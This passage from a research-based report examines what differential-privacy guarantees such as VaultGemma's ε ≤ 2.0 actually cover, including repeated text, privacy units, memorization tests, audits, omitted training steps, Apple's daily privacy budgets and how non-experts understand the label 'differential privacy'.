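| 1 | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 in 1.2 billion |
| 3 | 6 | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 21 million |
| 7 | 14 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 7,100 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.008 | 1 in 18 |
| 13 | 26 | above 1 | no limit |

At 13 copies, δ exceeds 1. Since no probability can be higher than 1, the inequality then holds for every algorithm, including one that prints the text in full. Many texts occur far more than 13 times. A software license or a press release may appear on thousands of separate web pages, and the maximum of seven applies only to how often Google's software drew the same document. Google filtered out some personal information and took steps to reduce recitation, but *VaultGemma* does not list duplicate removal among the filters.

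ε = 14 is a weak upper bound and does not prove that VaultGemma leaks anything. The calculation assumes that every copy has the greatest effect ε allows and that these effects compound, so actual leakage is probably much lower. The previous section's rough approximation of typical leakage for one VaultGemma sequence was μ ≈ 0.05. Seven copies would raise that to about 0.35, and an attacker who accepts 1% false alarms would then catch just over 2% of such texts. That estimate is not a guarantee, but Google could compute a guarantee by running its privacy accountant for groups of seven, and the result would probably be tighter than ε = 14.

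### One address on many pages

Google's announcement of the model, also titled *VaultGemma*, explains the unit in plain words. If a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact". If many sequences contain relevant information, the model will generally be able to provide it. This description is fair for a long secret such as the phone number above, but too strong for a fact with only a few possible values. If a model trained without the sequence would give someone's blood type correctly 10% of the time, then at ε = 2 a model trained with it could be right up to 74% of the time.

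To be useful, a language model has to learn facts that are repeated in its training text, such as the capital of France. VaultGemma, which was trained with DP, seems to have learned fewer of these facts. It scores 11% on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 1B, a model of similar size trained without DP. Gemma 3 is also newer and uses a different training recipe, so DP may not account for the whole difference.

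DP training cannot distinguish a well-known fact from a private one that is repeated. Suppose a woman's home address appears on 40 web pages. She wrote ten of them, and the other 30 come from company registers, club newsletters and people-search sites. The table compares three possible privacy units, all at ε = 2.

| Privacy unit | What one unit contains | Address on one page | Address on all 40 pages |
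|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | 1,024 tokens | Covered at ε = 2 | About 40 units, so no useful limit |
| Document | A whole page of any length | Covered at ε = 2 | 40 units, so no useful limit |
| User | Everything one person contributed | Covered at ε = 2 | Her ten pages count as one unit, but the other 30 belong to other people |

Changing the unit from sequences to documents helps when one long page contains a lot about her, but it doesn't help with the other 39 pages. The user unit is much stronger for people whose data consist mainly of their own writing. *Mind the Privacy Unit!* (2024) recommends the user unit for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset) because a record-level guarantee is weaker for people who contribute more records.

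The paper compares two ways to protect whole users. A developer can limit the number of records per user and make the guarantee for each record strict enough that the group-privacy total stays within the target, or change DP-SGD so that it samples users instead of records and caps each user's combined gradient. Both methods require the developer to know who contributed each record. Developers usually know this when they fine-tune a model on their customers' messages, but usually don't when they collect text from the open web. Google makes the same distinction in its VaultGemma announcement, calling sequences a natural choice for that model's data and recommending user-level DP where data maps clearly to users.

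Even a perfect record of who wrote each page would leave the address unprotected on the other 30 pages. To protect it everywhere, Google would have to treat everything written about a person as one unit, which would require finding every mention of every person in 13 trillion tokens.

### Two memorization tests of VaultGemma

Two groups have tested whether VaultGemma repeats its training text, and their results seem to conflict even though they used almost the same procedure. Both gave the model the first 50 tokens of a passage and checked whether it produced the next 50. Google found no memorization, as reported in *VaultGemma*. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi, 2026) reports that VaultGemma completed 7.6% of the passages tested word for word.

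| | Google's test | The test by Diwan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Passages | About 1 million, spread uniformly across the training sources | 14,460 that occur at least five times in the Pile |
| Where they came from | VaultGemma's training data | A public text collection |
| Exact completions by VaultGemma | None detected | 7.6% |
| Completions within 10% of the original | None detected | 12.7% |
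| Exact completions by models without DP | Lower in newer Gemma models, but memorization detectable in all of them | 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B, 13.6% for Gemma 7B |

The main difference is how the researchers chose the passages. Most passages in a uniform sample of web text occur only once or a few times, and Diwan and colleagues note that models almost never memorize text they have seen once. VaultGemma's guarantee is also strongest for such text. With the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of mostly English text, the researchers could pick passages known to be repeated. They used an existing benchmark, which also required that each opening have only one continuation in the Pile and that a model could be made to produce the ending. Because the benchmark selects passages that models tend to memorize, the 7.6% is not an estimate for ordinary text.

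Google's sample was also small compared with the training data. A result of zero in a million still allows, with 95% confidence, a true rate of up to three in a million. VaultGemma's data contain almost 13 billion sequences, so if the sample was representative, the model might be able to complete text from up to about 38,000 of them. The 7.6% that Diwan and colleagues found amounts to about 1,100 passages, which could account for all 38,000 sequences if each passage appeared in about 35.

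The DP guarantee does not rule out the 7.6% either. For an ending that nobody could guess, it allows a completion rate of at most 4 in 10 million if the passage was in five sequences, and 0.8% if it was in ten. If Google implemented the training correctly, many of the completed passages must have been in more than ten sequences, or their endings must have been partly predictable. At least one completion is evidence of real memorization. Given the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a 40-digit code that identifies a file, VaultGemma produced the other 20 digits, which nobody could guess from knowing English or programming.

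Other completed passages may involve no memorization. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) examines how a model can reproduce a passage that its training data does not contain. The explanation depends partly on how "contain" is defined. A strict definition requires the whole passage word for word, while looser definitions count near copies or overlapping runs of tokens. Near copies also matter for the privacy guarantee, because two slightly different versions of a text in separate sequences are separate privacy units, just as exact copies are.

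The Pile is a stand-in for VaultGemma's training data, which Google has not published. A passage that occurs five times in the Pile might occur thousands of times in Google's data, or never. A comparison with passages that were certainly absent from the training data would help separate memorization from correct guesses, but neither test of VaultGemma reports one.

It is also unclear how much of the drop from 10.9% to 7.6% is due to DP. Gemma 2 2B was built with a similar recipe but is about twice as large as VaultGemma, and larger models memorize more. Llama 3.2 1B is about the same size as VaultGemma but was trained on different data with a different recipe. Both comparisons suggest a reduction of about 30%, and Google's own test also suggests a reduction, but only a comparison with a model of the same size trained on the same data without DP could isolate DP's effect. The reduction persisted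 when Diwan and colleagues made the test easier or harder. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma completed 9.8% and Gemma 2 2B completed 13.6%. With endings of 75 tokens instead of 50, the figures were 4.3% and 7.8%.

Diwan and colleagues also sent the model 200 short prompts inviting it to supply contact details for people with common first names. In two cases, the answer matched a real person's publicly available information. This does not show memorization, as they acknowledge, because nobody outside Google can check whether those details were in the training data. The 1% rate is also hard to interpret. Their six templates and ten names make only 60 different prompts, and they set the model to give its most likely answer every time. Many of the 200 queries must therefore have been repeats with the same result.

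### What an audit can prove

Memorization tests count only passages that a model repeats. Privacy audits can also detect leakage from a model that never repeats its training text, because the auditor only tries to tell which records were in the data. In a typical audit, the developer creates artificial records (canaries) and randomly adds some of them to the training data. The auditor then runs a membership inference attack and counts how many of the included canaries it correctly identifies and how many of the excluded ones it wrongly labels as included.

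*Canaries in the Bank* (2026), a user-level audit of a method for generating synthetic data, shows how to convert these counts into a statement about ε. Rearranging the DP inequality gives

ε ≥ ln((share caught − δ) / false-alarm rate)

The result is a lower bound on ε, while a privacy accountant gives an upper bound. For example, if an attack on a model with a published ε ≤ 2 caught 30% of canaries with a 1% false alarm rate, the true ε would be at least ln 30, or 3.4. The published figure would be wrong, most likely because of an error in the training code or the accounting. If the attack caught only 3%, the lower bound would be 1.1, so the true ε could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2. A better attack might raise the lower bound.

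The number of canaries also limits what an audit can prove. If 1,000 left-out canaries cause no false alarms, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the true false-alarm rate is below about 0.3%. Even an attack that makes no mistakes could then prove no more than ε ≥ 5.8. *Canaries in the Bank* accounts for this by putting cautious confidence limits on both rates before calculating the bound.

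In early experiments, the gap between the two bounds was very large. In *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*, Jayaraman and Evans (2019) trained simple classifiers on 10,000 records with values of ε from 0.01 to 1,000. They measured leakage as the share of training-set members correctly identified minus the false-alarm rate, so 0 means no leakage and 1 means complete exposure. In the leakiest setting for one type of classifier, with ε = 1,000, leakage averaged only about 0.10, even though the formal guarantee at that ε sets no meaningful limit on leakage.

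The experiment doesn't show that large epsilons are safe in practice. The same attack did little better against a version of the classifier trained without privacy noise. When the attack identified a record as a member, it was right 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The low leakage therefore came from the simple model or the weak attack, and DP contributed little. Jayaraman and Evans warned that stronger attacks might exist.

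An average over many records can also hide severe harm to a few. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) illustrates this with an absurd defense that announces whether one particular person's record was in the data and reveals nothing about anyone else. In a test on 50,000 records, an attacker could beat guesswork by at most 1 in 50,000, so the defense would look almost perfect even though it gives that person no privacy. It could not satisfy DP with any useful ε and δ, because the DP inequality has to hold for each record separately.

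They then re-examined five real defenses that had no formal guarantee, using attacks adapted to each defense and focusing on the most vulnerable records. Leakage was about ten times as high as earlier evaluations had suggested. They also trained a model using DP-SGD with so little noise that its formal guarantee was meaningless. This model still protected those records better than any of the five defenses at similar accuracy. DP training can therefore reduce leakage even when its ε offers no useful assurance, but only a strong test can show this.

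Google's memorization test has the weakness that Aerni and colleagues describe. It gives an average rate over a large sample, which can be near zero even if a few unusual or heavily repeated texts are completely exposed. Their criticism applies less to VaultGemma as a whole, because the model also has a formal guarantee for each sequence. People whose information appears in many sequences have the most reason for concern.

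### Recent audits of language models

Two models with the same ε can memorize very different amounts. In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 and Llama 2 models many times with DP-SGD, using different batch sizes, numbers of steps and learning rates (which set how far each update moves the parameters). They adjusted the noise so that all models in a group had the same ε and δ, and kept only those that performed well on their task. In one group, fine-tuned on invented author profiles at ε = 8, some models could name the genre of more than 80% of the authors, while others could do so for almost none.

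Models trained with higher learning rates, for longer or with larger batches memorized more. The calculation of ε does not include the learning rate, so a developer can raise it and increase memorization without changing the published number. Hu and colleagues conclude that regulators should not use ε as a certificate. If a model with ε = 8 passes a memorization test, another model with ε = 4 could still fail it.

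The privacy unit partly explains this result. Paraphrases had quadrupled the size of the dataset with the 80% figure. If one fact appears in four records, the guarantee for that fact is ε = 32, which rules out almost nothing. A genre is also much easier to guess than a phone number, so even ε = 8 would allow a model to go from an occasional lucky guess to near certainty. The guarantee held, but a reader who took ε = 8 as a measure of how much the models would reveal about an author would have been badly misled.

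Hu and colleagues also checked whether an audit could identify the models that memorized most, and found that it couldn't. The audit's lower bounds had almost no relationship with the memorization scores (rank correlation −0.13). The audit may have been too weak to measure the true leakage, or membership inference and memorization tests may measure different things. The experiments do not settle which explanation is right, and until other work does, a good result on one kind of test is poor evidence about the other.

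The choice of attack can change a result just as much. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned the one-billion-parameter model Pythia with DP and attacked the resulting models in several ways. They scored each attack by how often it ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training data. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For models with ε = 8, fine-tuned on text unlike Pythia's original training data, a weaker attack scored 0.51 on average, which on its own would have suggested that the models leaked almost nothing, but a stronger attack scored 0.73.

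They also report that leakage is higher when the fine-tuning text resembles the model's original training data, even if the two do not overlap. At ε = 8, the stronger attack scored 0.78 on average on familiar kinds of text and 0.73 on unfamiliar ones. But when they fine-tuned only the last layer, the score was lower on familiar text (0.70) than on unfamiliar text (0.87).

Some of these scores are too high to come from leakage alone. If an experimenter assigns texts to the training set at random, a guarantee of ε = 0.1 limits the expected score to about 0.55. The stronger attack averaged 0.61 on unfamiliar text at that level, and reached 0.80 for one model fine-tuned on computer code. Chance, differences between the two sets of texts or an error in the DP training could explain the excess. The gap between the weak and strong attacks is still a useful warning, but the individual scores don't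 reliably measure how much leaked despite DP.

Leakage test results also depend on the choice of canaries. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Gemma model on the Enron emails, a public archive of messages from a bankrupt energy company. They used DP-SGD with a noise multiplier of 1/256, about 157 times smaller than VaultGemma's. The formal guarantee was μ ≈ 13,000, which is no protection. They treated a measured μ above 1.35 as concerning leakage, because at that level an attacker who accepts 25% false alarms catches 75% of the canaries.

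Only a new type of canary revealed leakage above this threshold. A language model had written these canaries to resemble the real emails but be unusual enough to stand out. An auditor using only the older types would have seen no reason to reject a noise level that Mitchell and colleagues consider unsafe. They say a clean audit is necessary but often not sufficient for calling a model private, and recommend using formal methods such as DP-SGD as well.

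Two features of their method would help with the open questions about VaultGemma. They insert some canaries several times, up to 30 in their experiments without DP, so they can measure how leakage grows with repetition instead of relying on the group-privacy bound. They also test the model on similar canaries that were left out of training and subtract the number it completes from the total. This corrects for lucky guesses, which the results of Diwan and colleagues may include.

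Outsiders cannot easily do the same, because canaries must be inserted before or during training. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for auditing a model after its release. The auditor needs some texts that were certainly in the training data, such as old Wikipedia pages, and some that certainly were not, such as pages written later. But the two sets also differ in other ways. If the known training texts are books from before 2020 and the others are books from after 2023, anyone can tell them apart by vocabulary and topic without using the model. A careless auditor would count that as leakage and could find a violation in a model that had learned nothing from its data.

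Cebere and colleagues correct for this by estimating how well the texts alone reveal which set they belong to, and discounting the attack's success accordingly. They obtained valid lower bounds for an image classifier and a small GPT-2 model. But the correction is conservative when the two sets differ greatly, so the audit may miss real leakage. The method also requires knowing at least part of the training data, and outsiders have VaultGemma's full weights but no list of its training texts. Google could have planted canaries during training, but *VaultGemma* reports only the memorization test.

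## What the count can leave out, and the incentive to report a small number

A privacy accountant calculates ε only for the data and computations that the developer enters. A developer who wants a smaller ε can add noise, which usually makes the model worse, or leave things out of the count, which doesn't affect the model. The table gives four examples in which the counting changes but the system and its noise stay the same.

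| System | Broad count | ε | Narrow count | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model with ordinary pretraining and DP fine-tuning | All training data | No finite value | Fine-tuning data | 0.1 |
| Patient table with randomized diagnoses | Whole records | No finite value | Diagnoses | 1.1 |
| 10,000 phones that send noisy updates to a server | What the server receives | 8 | What the server publishes | About 0.08 |
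| Apple's data collection on an iPhone with iOS 10 | 30 days | 420 | One day | 14 |

### DP for fine-tuning only

During pretraining, which comes before fine-tuning, a language model learns language and facts from a huge amount of general text, mostly from the web. If a developer uses ordinary training for pretraining and DP-SGD for fine-tuning, the DP inequality compares two models whose fine-tuning data differ by one record. Both models have the same pretraining data, so the inequality doesn't limit what either model reveals about the pretraining data.

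*Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2024) illustrates this with an invented company that fine-tunes GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, on its customers' chat messages. The company uses DP with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻¹² and promises that the model preserves privacy. When a customer, Peter W., starts typing a sentence about his own phone number, the model completes it correctly and adds his fax number and addresses. The company can truthfully reply that the guarantee held, because the phone number came from the pretraining data. Peter had included it in a report to the government years before. Although the company is invented, Peter W. is a real person, and GPT-2 can actually reproduce his phone number.

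Tramèr and colleagues argue that a model can raise privacy concerns even when it repeats public information such as this number, because people publish things for a particular purpose, and sometimes without knowing it. GPT-2's training data included a transcript of a chat-room conversation about sensitive political topics, whose participants probably didn't know that anyone had recorded them. In another case, a programmer reportedly uploaded a cryptocurrency wallet key by accident. The coding assistant Copilot memorized it, and another user withdrew money from the wallet. A model can reveal such details to people who would not otherwise have come across them. Tramèr and colleagues present this as a moral argument and leave the legal question open.

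Developers have a strong incentive to leave pretraining out of the privacy count. Tramèr and colleagues compare image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard set of pictures in 1,000 categories. The best classifier they cite that was trained from scratch with DP at ε = 8 gets about 39% of the pictures right. Another, pretrained without DP on 4 billion web images and then fine-tuned with DP, gets 86.8% right at ε = 1. Accuracy and ε both improved because most of the learning happened in pretraining, which ε doesn't cover. In the extreme case, a model called CLIP classifies 96.2% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly without any training on that dataset, so its ε for CIFAR-10 is 0.

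Language models show a similar gap. Ponomareva and colleagues cite a model that lost about 3% of its performance when researchers fine-tuned it at ε = 6.7, and another that lost 34% when researchers pretrained it from scratch at ε = 6.06.

CIFAR-10 results from models pretrained on ImageNet may exaggerate how well DP fine-tuning works on sensitive data. Every category in CIFAR-10 also occurs in ImageNet, so the model can already recognize a cat, for example, before DP fine-tuning begins. Cyffers adds that if the same record occurs in both pretraining and fine-tuning, an accurate ε has to cover both.

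DP fine-tuning is still useful when the fine-tuning data are the sensitive part, such as hospital notes that were never on the web. The guarantee holds for those notes regardless of what the model learned in pretraining. Tramèr and colleagues object to calling the whole model private. They suggest pretraining on carefully selected text or on data whose owners have agreed to this use, though it is unclear whether such data would work as well.

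Google's *VaultGemma* paper makes the same criticism, warning that DP fine-tuning alone "can create a false sense of security". The researchers consider the risk greater for models with downloadable weights, because attackers can examine these as closely as they like. VaultGemma's ε ≤ 2.0 therefore covers pretraining, the stage that most developers leave out. By Google's own comparison, the model performs about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier.

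### Protecting only the label

A classifier learns to predict a label, such as a diagnosis, from features, such as age and symptoms. Under label DP, the two datasets in the inequality differ only in one person's label. Protecting only labels requires less noise than protecting whole records. Ponomareva and colleagues cite an image classifier that lost only 3% of its performance with label DP at ε = 8.

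Suppose a hospital has a table of names, ages, symptoms and yes-or-no diagnoses. It randomizes each diagnosis with the two-coin procedure used in surveys, which gives ε = 1.1. The hospital could then publish the whole table, including the real names and symptoms, and the label guarantee would still be ε = 1.1, because it only compares tables that differ in one person's diagnosis. If the guarantee had to cover whole records, no finite ε would hold.

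Label DP makes sense if the people who see the result already know the features. An advertising company, for example, may know which pages somebody visited but not which advertisements they clicked. Cyffers considers label DP deeply misleading as a way to report a small ε. If a model predicts a disease accurately from the symptoms, the unprotected symptoms reveal almost as much as the diagnosis. She would worry less about a larger ε that covered the whole record.

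### Trusting the server

With local DP, each person's device adds noise before sending anything, so the guarantee holds even against the company that collects the data. With central DP, the guarantee covers only what the company publishes, so people have to trust the company with the data they send. The same system can have both a local ε and a central ε.

Take 10,000 phones that each add Gaussian noise to an update and send it to a server, which publishes the sum. The noise in different messages partly cancels out, so the noise in the sum is only √10,000 = 100 times as large as in one message. One phone's contribution is no larger in the sum than in its own message, so it is 100 times as small relative to the noise. Cyffers gives the general rule that a local ε for each of n participants becomes roughly ε/√n centrally. A local ε of 8 would therefore become 0.08. (The exact formula for Gaussian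 noise gives about 0.05 at δ = 10⁻⁵.)

Both figures are correct, but they apply to different observers. For an attacker who sees only the published sum, ε is at most 0.08, so a 50% initial confidence can rise to about 52%, ignoring δ. For an employee or hacker who reads the individual messages, the limit is 8, and confidence can reach 99.97%. Cyffers concludes that if both companies secure their servers equally well, nobody should reject a local system because its ε is √n times that of a central one. The division by √n is not a real improvement, although a trusted server can bring real ones, for example by removing outliers before it adds noise.

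### Apple's daily budget

Apple announced in June 2016 that it would use local DP to collect some data about how people used its devices, but it did not publish ε. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, worked out the values by decompiling the software, following it in a debugger and changing its settings.

When somebody typed an emoji or an unfamiliar word, the Mac added noise to it and stored the result. Every 18 hours, it selected some stored records for a report to Apple. Each feature had an allowance of records, which the Mac topped up once a day.

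| Feature | ε per record | Records added to the allowance each day | ε per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lookup hints (search suggestions) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deep links (links to pages inside apps) | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | | | 16 |

The settings permitted a total epsilon of 16 a day, but no device in the study used all of it. Macs did not yet collect deep links, so their total was 6 a day. iPhones with iOS 10.1.1 collected deep links but were allowed only one new word a day, so their total was 14.

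Added up over 30 days, daily limits of 6, 14 and 16 allow a total ε of 180, 420 and 480. At 14 a day, an iPhone could reach 5,110 after a year. Unused allowance carried over, so a user who typed no emoji for 20 days could later send 20 of them in two days. Tang and colleagues found no limit on the lifetime total.

In a simplified survey, someone who answers a yes-or-no question once at ε = 1 gives the true answer 73% of the time. If they answer the same question every day for 30 days with fresh noise, an observer who takes the majority of all their answers will be right about 99.6% of the time. Apple's reports were more complicated, and a person's emoji use varies from day to day, but habits can persist for months. Blanco-Justicia, Sánchez and colleagues (2022), in *A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy*, therefore call it severely flawed to treat one person's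 data from different days as independent.

The observer has to know which reports came from the same person, and Apple took steps to keep reports from being linked in this way. Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview*, a later document, states that reports carry no identifier, that Apple doesn't store IP addresses and that it keeps the data for at most 18 months. If Apple follows these rules, the ε for a single report describes the practical risk better than the monthly total does. But users then have to trust Apple's handling of the reports, which local DP was meant to make unnecessary. The digital rights organization Access Now welcomed these protections but pointed out that, measured by ε, the privacy loss still had no long-term limit.

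Apple's overview also gives "per-donation" budgets (ε). The budget is 4 for emoji, with one donation a day; 4 for most other features, with two a day; and 2 for types of health data, with one a day. Apple did not publish a total, but the listed features together allow an ε of 30 or 38 a day, depending on whether two of them share a limit, and so at least 900 a month.

Later accounts of the case were often unclear about what the numbers covered. Cyffers writes that Apple had advertised a budget of 1, but Tang and colleagues report that Apple had advertised no value. They found the 1 in the code, where it was the ε for a single record of some types. The technology site 9to5Mac reported that macOS used "an epsilon of 6" and iOS 10 one of 14 without saying that these were daily figures, although it quoted Frank McSherry, a co-inventor of DP, calling 14 per day "relatively pointless".

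Blanco-Justicia and colleagues give Apple's range as 6 to 43, also without stating the time period. The 43 is probably the sum of the iPhone's 14 and an increase of at least 29 a day that Tang and colleagues saw in a test version of iOS 11. After a month, an ε of 14 per day is thirty times a fixed ε of 14, so even specialists who remember only the number can be far off.

### Uncounted steps in AI training

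AI developers also use the same data more than once while building a model, and the published ε may cover only the final training run. Some of the other uses matter much more than the rest.

**Successive releases** trained on the same data can be the most important omission. Gemma 2 was trained on the same data as VaultGemma but without differential privacy, so no finite ε limits what someone with both models can learn about a text in that data. VaultGemma's ε ≤ 2.0 limits only what VaultGemma adds, so it does little for a person whose details Gemma 2 has memorized.

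**Later fine-tuning** matters when the new data are sensitive. If a clinic fine-tunes VaultGemma on patient letters without DP, the letters have no guarantee. The same applies to distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Ponomareva and colleagues explain that the small model has the same guarantee as the larger one if the developer uses public data for this step. If the developer uses private data, this step also needs DP training. Compressing a finished model by removing or rounding its weights does not weaken the guarantee, because the software uses only the weights.

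**Hyperparameter tuning** means training many trial models to choose settings such as the learning rate. The choice depends on the data, so it can reveal something about them. Ponomareva and colleagues report ε = 0.59 for one pass through a dataset of a million records and 4.62 for 100 passes, with a noise multiplier of 1, batches of 5,000 and δ = 10⁻⁶. One way to account for tuning is to treat every trial as an extra pass. A developer who ran 99 one-pass trials and counted only the final run would report 0.59 instead of 4.62.

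Some methods account for the trials with a smaller increase in ε. Papernot and Steinke, in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* (2021), choose the number of trials at random and release only the best model, so ε grows slowly with the number of trials. Koskela and Kulkarni, in *Practical Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Subsampling* (2023), note that such methods still commonly raise ε considerably, and they reduce the increase by tuning on a random part of the data.

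The practical risk is probably much smaller than these figures suggest, since a few settings can reveal only a little about any one text. But Papernot and Steinke showed that the choice of settings can expose unusual records in small models if the trials run without DP. Google chose VaultGemma's settings using many smaller training runs, including seven with different learning rates for each setup. *VaultGemma* reports ε and the settings of the final run, but adds nothing to ε for these experiments.

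**Batch sampling** can make the reported ε wrong even for the final run. Privacy accountants usually calculate ε as if records were chosen at random for each batch, but many developers shuffle the data once and work through it in order, which is faster. Ponomareva and colleagues found that many papers, going back to the 2016 work that introduced DP-SGD for deep learning, trained on shuffled data but reported the smaller ε for random sampling. Researchers don't yet know how much this understates the true value. Google avoided the problem with VaultGemma by sampling at random and using an accounting method designed for its version of sampling.

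The tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, reveals little about a single private text but can reveal that a large collection was in the training data. The usual method starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of symbols, so only frequent strings become tokens. Suppose the cutoff is 1,000 occurrences, and a nickname occurs 400 times in one forum and 700 times everywhere else. If the nickname is a token, anyone who knows these figures can conclude that the forum was in the training data.

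Tong, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, tried to infer whether a tokenizer had been trained on a given dataset. They trained other tokenizers with and without the dataset and compared their vocabularies with the target's. Their best attack scored 0.771 against a tokenizer with 200,000 tokens, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They also point to "davidjl", a string from one Reddit user's data that is a token in OpenAI's tokenizers. Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, traced the leak to tokens that are rare in general but common in the dataset, and got better overall scores with 20 or fewer comparison tokenizers instead of 96. Removing rare tokens weakened their attack but didn't stop it.

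Google describes VaultGemma's tokenizer, which it also uses for Gemini, as "non-private". A phone number that occurs once will not become a token, but a publisher or forum could have reason to care that the tokenizer is not private.

Filtering usually has little effect on ε. A filter that judges each document separately, for example by deleting pages with certain personal details, adds nothing to ε, because one document cannot affect what happens to another. Removing duplicates can raise ε. If adding one document causes the software to delete another, two records change, and by the group-privacy rule a guarantee of ε = 2 becomes ε = 4. *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing* (Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf, 2024) notes that privacy accounting frequently overlooks this increase, and derives upper limits on it for several common preprocessing steps, including duplicate removal.

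### Goodhart's law and the defense of epsilon

Cyffers connects such omissions to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops measuring well once people make it a target. Her example is the unemployment figure, which, once it became politically important, often fell more because officials had stopped counting some of the unemployed than because more people had found work. In her view, DP researchers have made ε a target in the same way, and the results include public pretraining, label DP and central accounting. She also thinks the pressure to report a small ε discourages good research, because reviewers may reject a new algorithm whose ε is large only because nobody has yet found a tight way to analyze it.

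Her examples show clearly that narrower counting lowers ε, but they are weaker evidence that people count narrowly for that reason. Researchers also pretrain on public data because it produces far better models, and they did so before DP was a consideration. Apple had no published ε to improve. With VaultGemma, Google accepted a much weaker model so that the guarantee would cover pretraining. Companies still have an incentive to count narrowly. One that fine-tunes an ordinary model at ε = 0.1 can advertise a number 20 times smaller than VaultGemma's, even though its guarantee leaves nearly all the training data unprotected.

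Cyffers nevertheless defends ε, arguing that it is hard to interpret because privacy itself is hard to measure. 87% of respondents to the 1990 US census could be identified from their ZIP code, birth date and sex alone, though organizations long thought that removing names from a dataset would protect people. Whether a disclosure does harm also depends on who receives the information and for what purpose, and no single number can capture that. She compares ε with accuracy, which researchers still report even though most people cannot say what accuracy a medical test needs.

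Cyffers also worries that decision-makers who hear that nobody knows how to set ε may choose a method that seems easier to explain but guarantees nothing. One such method, k-anonymity, makes each person in a dataset look the same as at least k − 1 others. Two k-anonymous releases of the same data can still identify somebody when combined, whereas DP budgets add up predictably. Another, InstaHide, disguises training images by mixing them. Its promoters kept claiming it protected privacy after researchers had reconstructed the original images. Cyffers wants the burden of proof to fall on anyone who claims to protect privacy without DP.

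Blanco-Justicia and colleagues disagree, arguing that DP training with usable accuracy needs an ε so large that it guarantees nothing in advance, so developers have to test the protection afterwards, as with any other method. In their experiments, ordinary techniques that stop a model from fitting its training data too closely gave a better balance of accuracy, privacy and speed than DP training.

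The evidence on alternatives mostly favors Cyffers. In tests by Aerni and colleagues, even DP-SGD with a meaningless ε did better than five defenses without a guarantee. Ponomareva and colleagues cite a language model trained at ε = 320, from which attackers extracted training text 15 times less often than from a model trained without DP. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues are right that an ε of 320 provides no meaningful guarantee, but rejecting the training method because of that number would mean losing real protection.

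Cyffers's defense works well against the complaint that ε doesn't tell people how much risk they run, since no other measure does either. It works less well for the omissions described here, which aren't caused by the difficulty of measuring privacy. The harm Peter W. suffers when a model recites his phone number is hard to quantify, but the company knows whether its ε covered the pretraining data, and he doesn't. A developer could state in one sentence which data and period ε covers, just as researchers who report a model's accuracy name the test they used.

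## What people believe when told that differential privacy protects data

A developer who announces a model trained with differential privacy at ε ≤ 2.0 gives readers a label, "differential privacy", and a number. Critics often say such announcements mislead people. This complaint can mean three different things, and researchers have tested some of them much more thoroughly than others.

| Claim | Tested on non-experts? | Result |
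|---|---|---|
| Readers expect too much from the words "differential privacy" | Yes, in several large surveys about sharing personal data | Descriptions raise expectations, and many of these are wrong if a company keeps the raw data |
| Readers trust a bare ε too much | Barely, in one experiment and its replication | The size of ε had no detectable effect on sharing, but nobody measured trust in the number |
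| Readers rank products by ε | No | Research on other kinds of numbers suggests that they might |

No published experiment seems to have shown non-experts an unexplained ε for an AI model. *SoK* (Dibia, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) reviews 27 studies of how people use or understand differential privacy, found in a July 2024 literature search. It describes no such experiment, and no later one has been found. Most research with ordinary users asks whether they would share their own data, so the evidence is strongest for the label "differential privacy".

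### What the label makes people expect

Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021) ran the main test of the label in *I need a better description*. They collected 76 descriptions of differential privacy (DP) from companies, news media and academic papers, sorted them into six themes, and tested one short description for each theme. They wrote five of these, modeled on the originals, and took the sixth, a technical one, from the academic literature. One called DP the "gold standard" of data privacy, one mentioned statistical noise, one named Apple and Uber as users, and one promised "almost no risk". None of the six gave an ε, and, like most of the originals, none explained whether the noise is added on the user's device (local DP) or only when the company publishes results (central DP).

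They then surveyed 2,424 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Respondents imagined being asked to share either their salary with a pay-transparency group or their medical records with a research charity. In the first survey, 1,216 people chose which of six possible disclosures they would want to know more about before deciding whether to share. In the second, 1,208 people read one of the six descriptions, or nothing about DP, and judged whether each disclosure could happen.

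| Who or what might reveal the data | People who wanted to know more | Descriptions (of six) that raised expectations of protection | Odds ratios for those descriptions | Does central DP protect against it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another organization that receives the data | 60% | 3 | 1.90–2.27 | No |
| The organization itself | 55% | 0 | – | No |
| Hackers | 52% | 4 | 1.86–2.58 | No |
| A data analyst at the organization | 44% | 5 | 1.99–2.46 | No |
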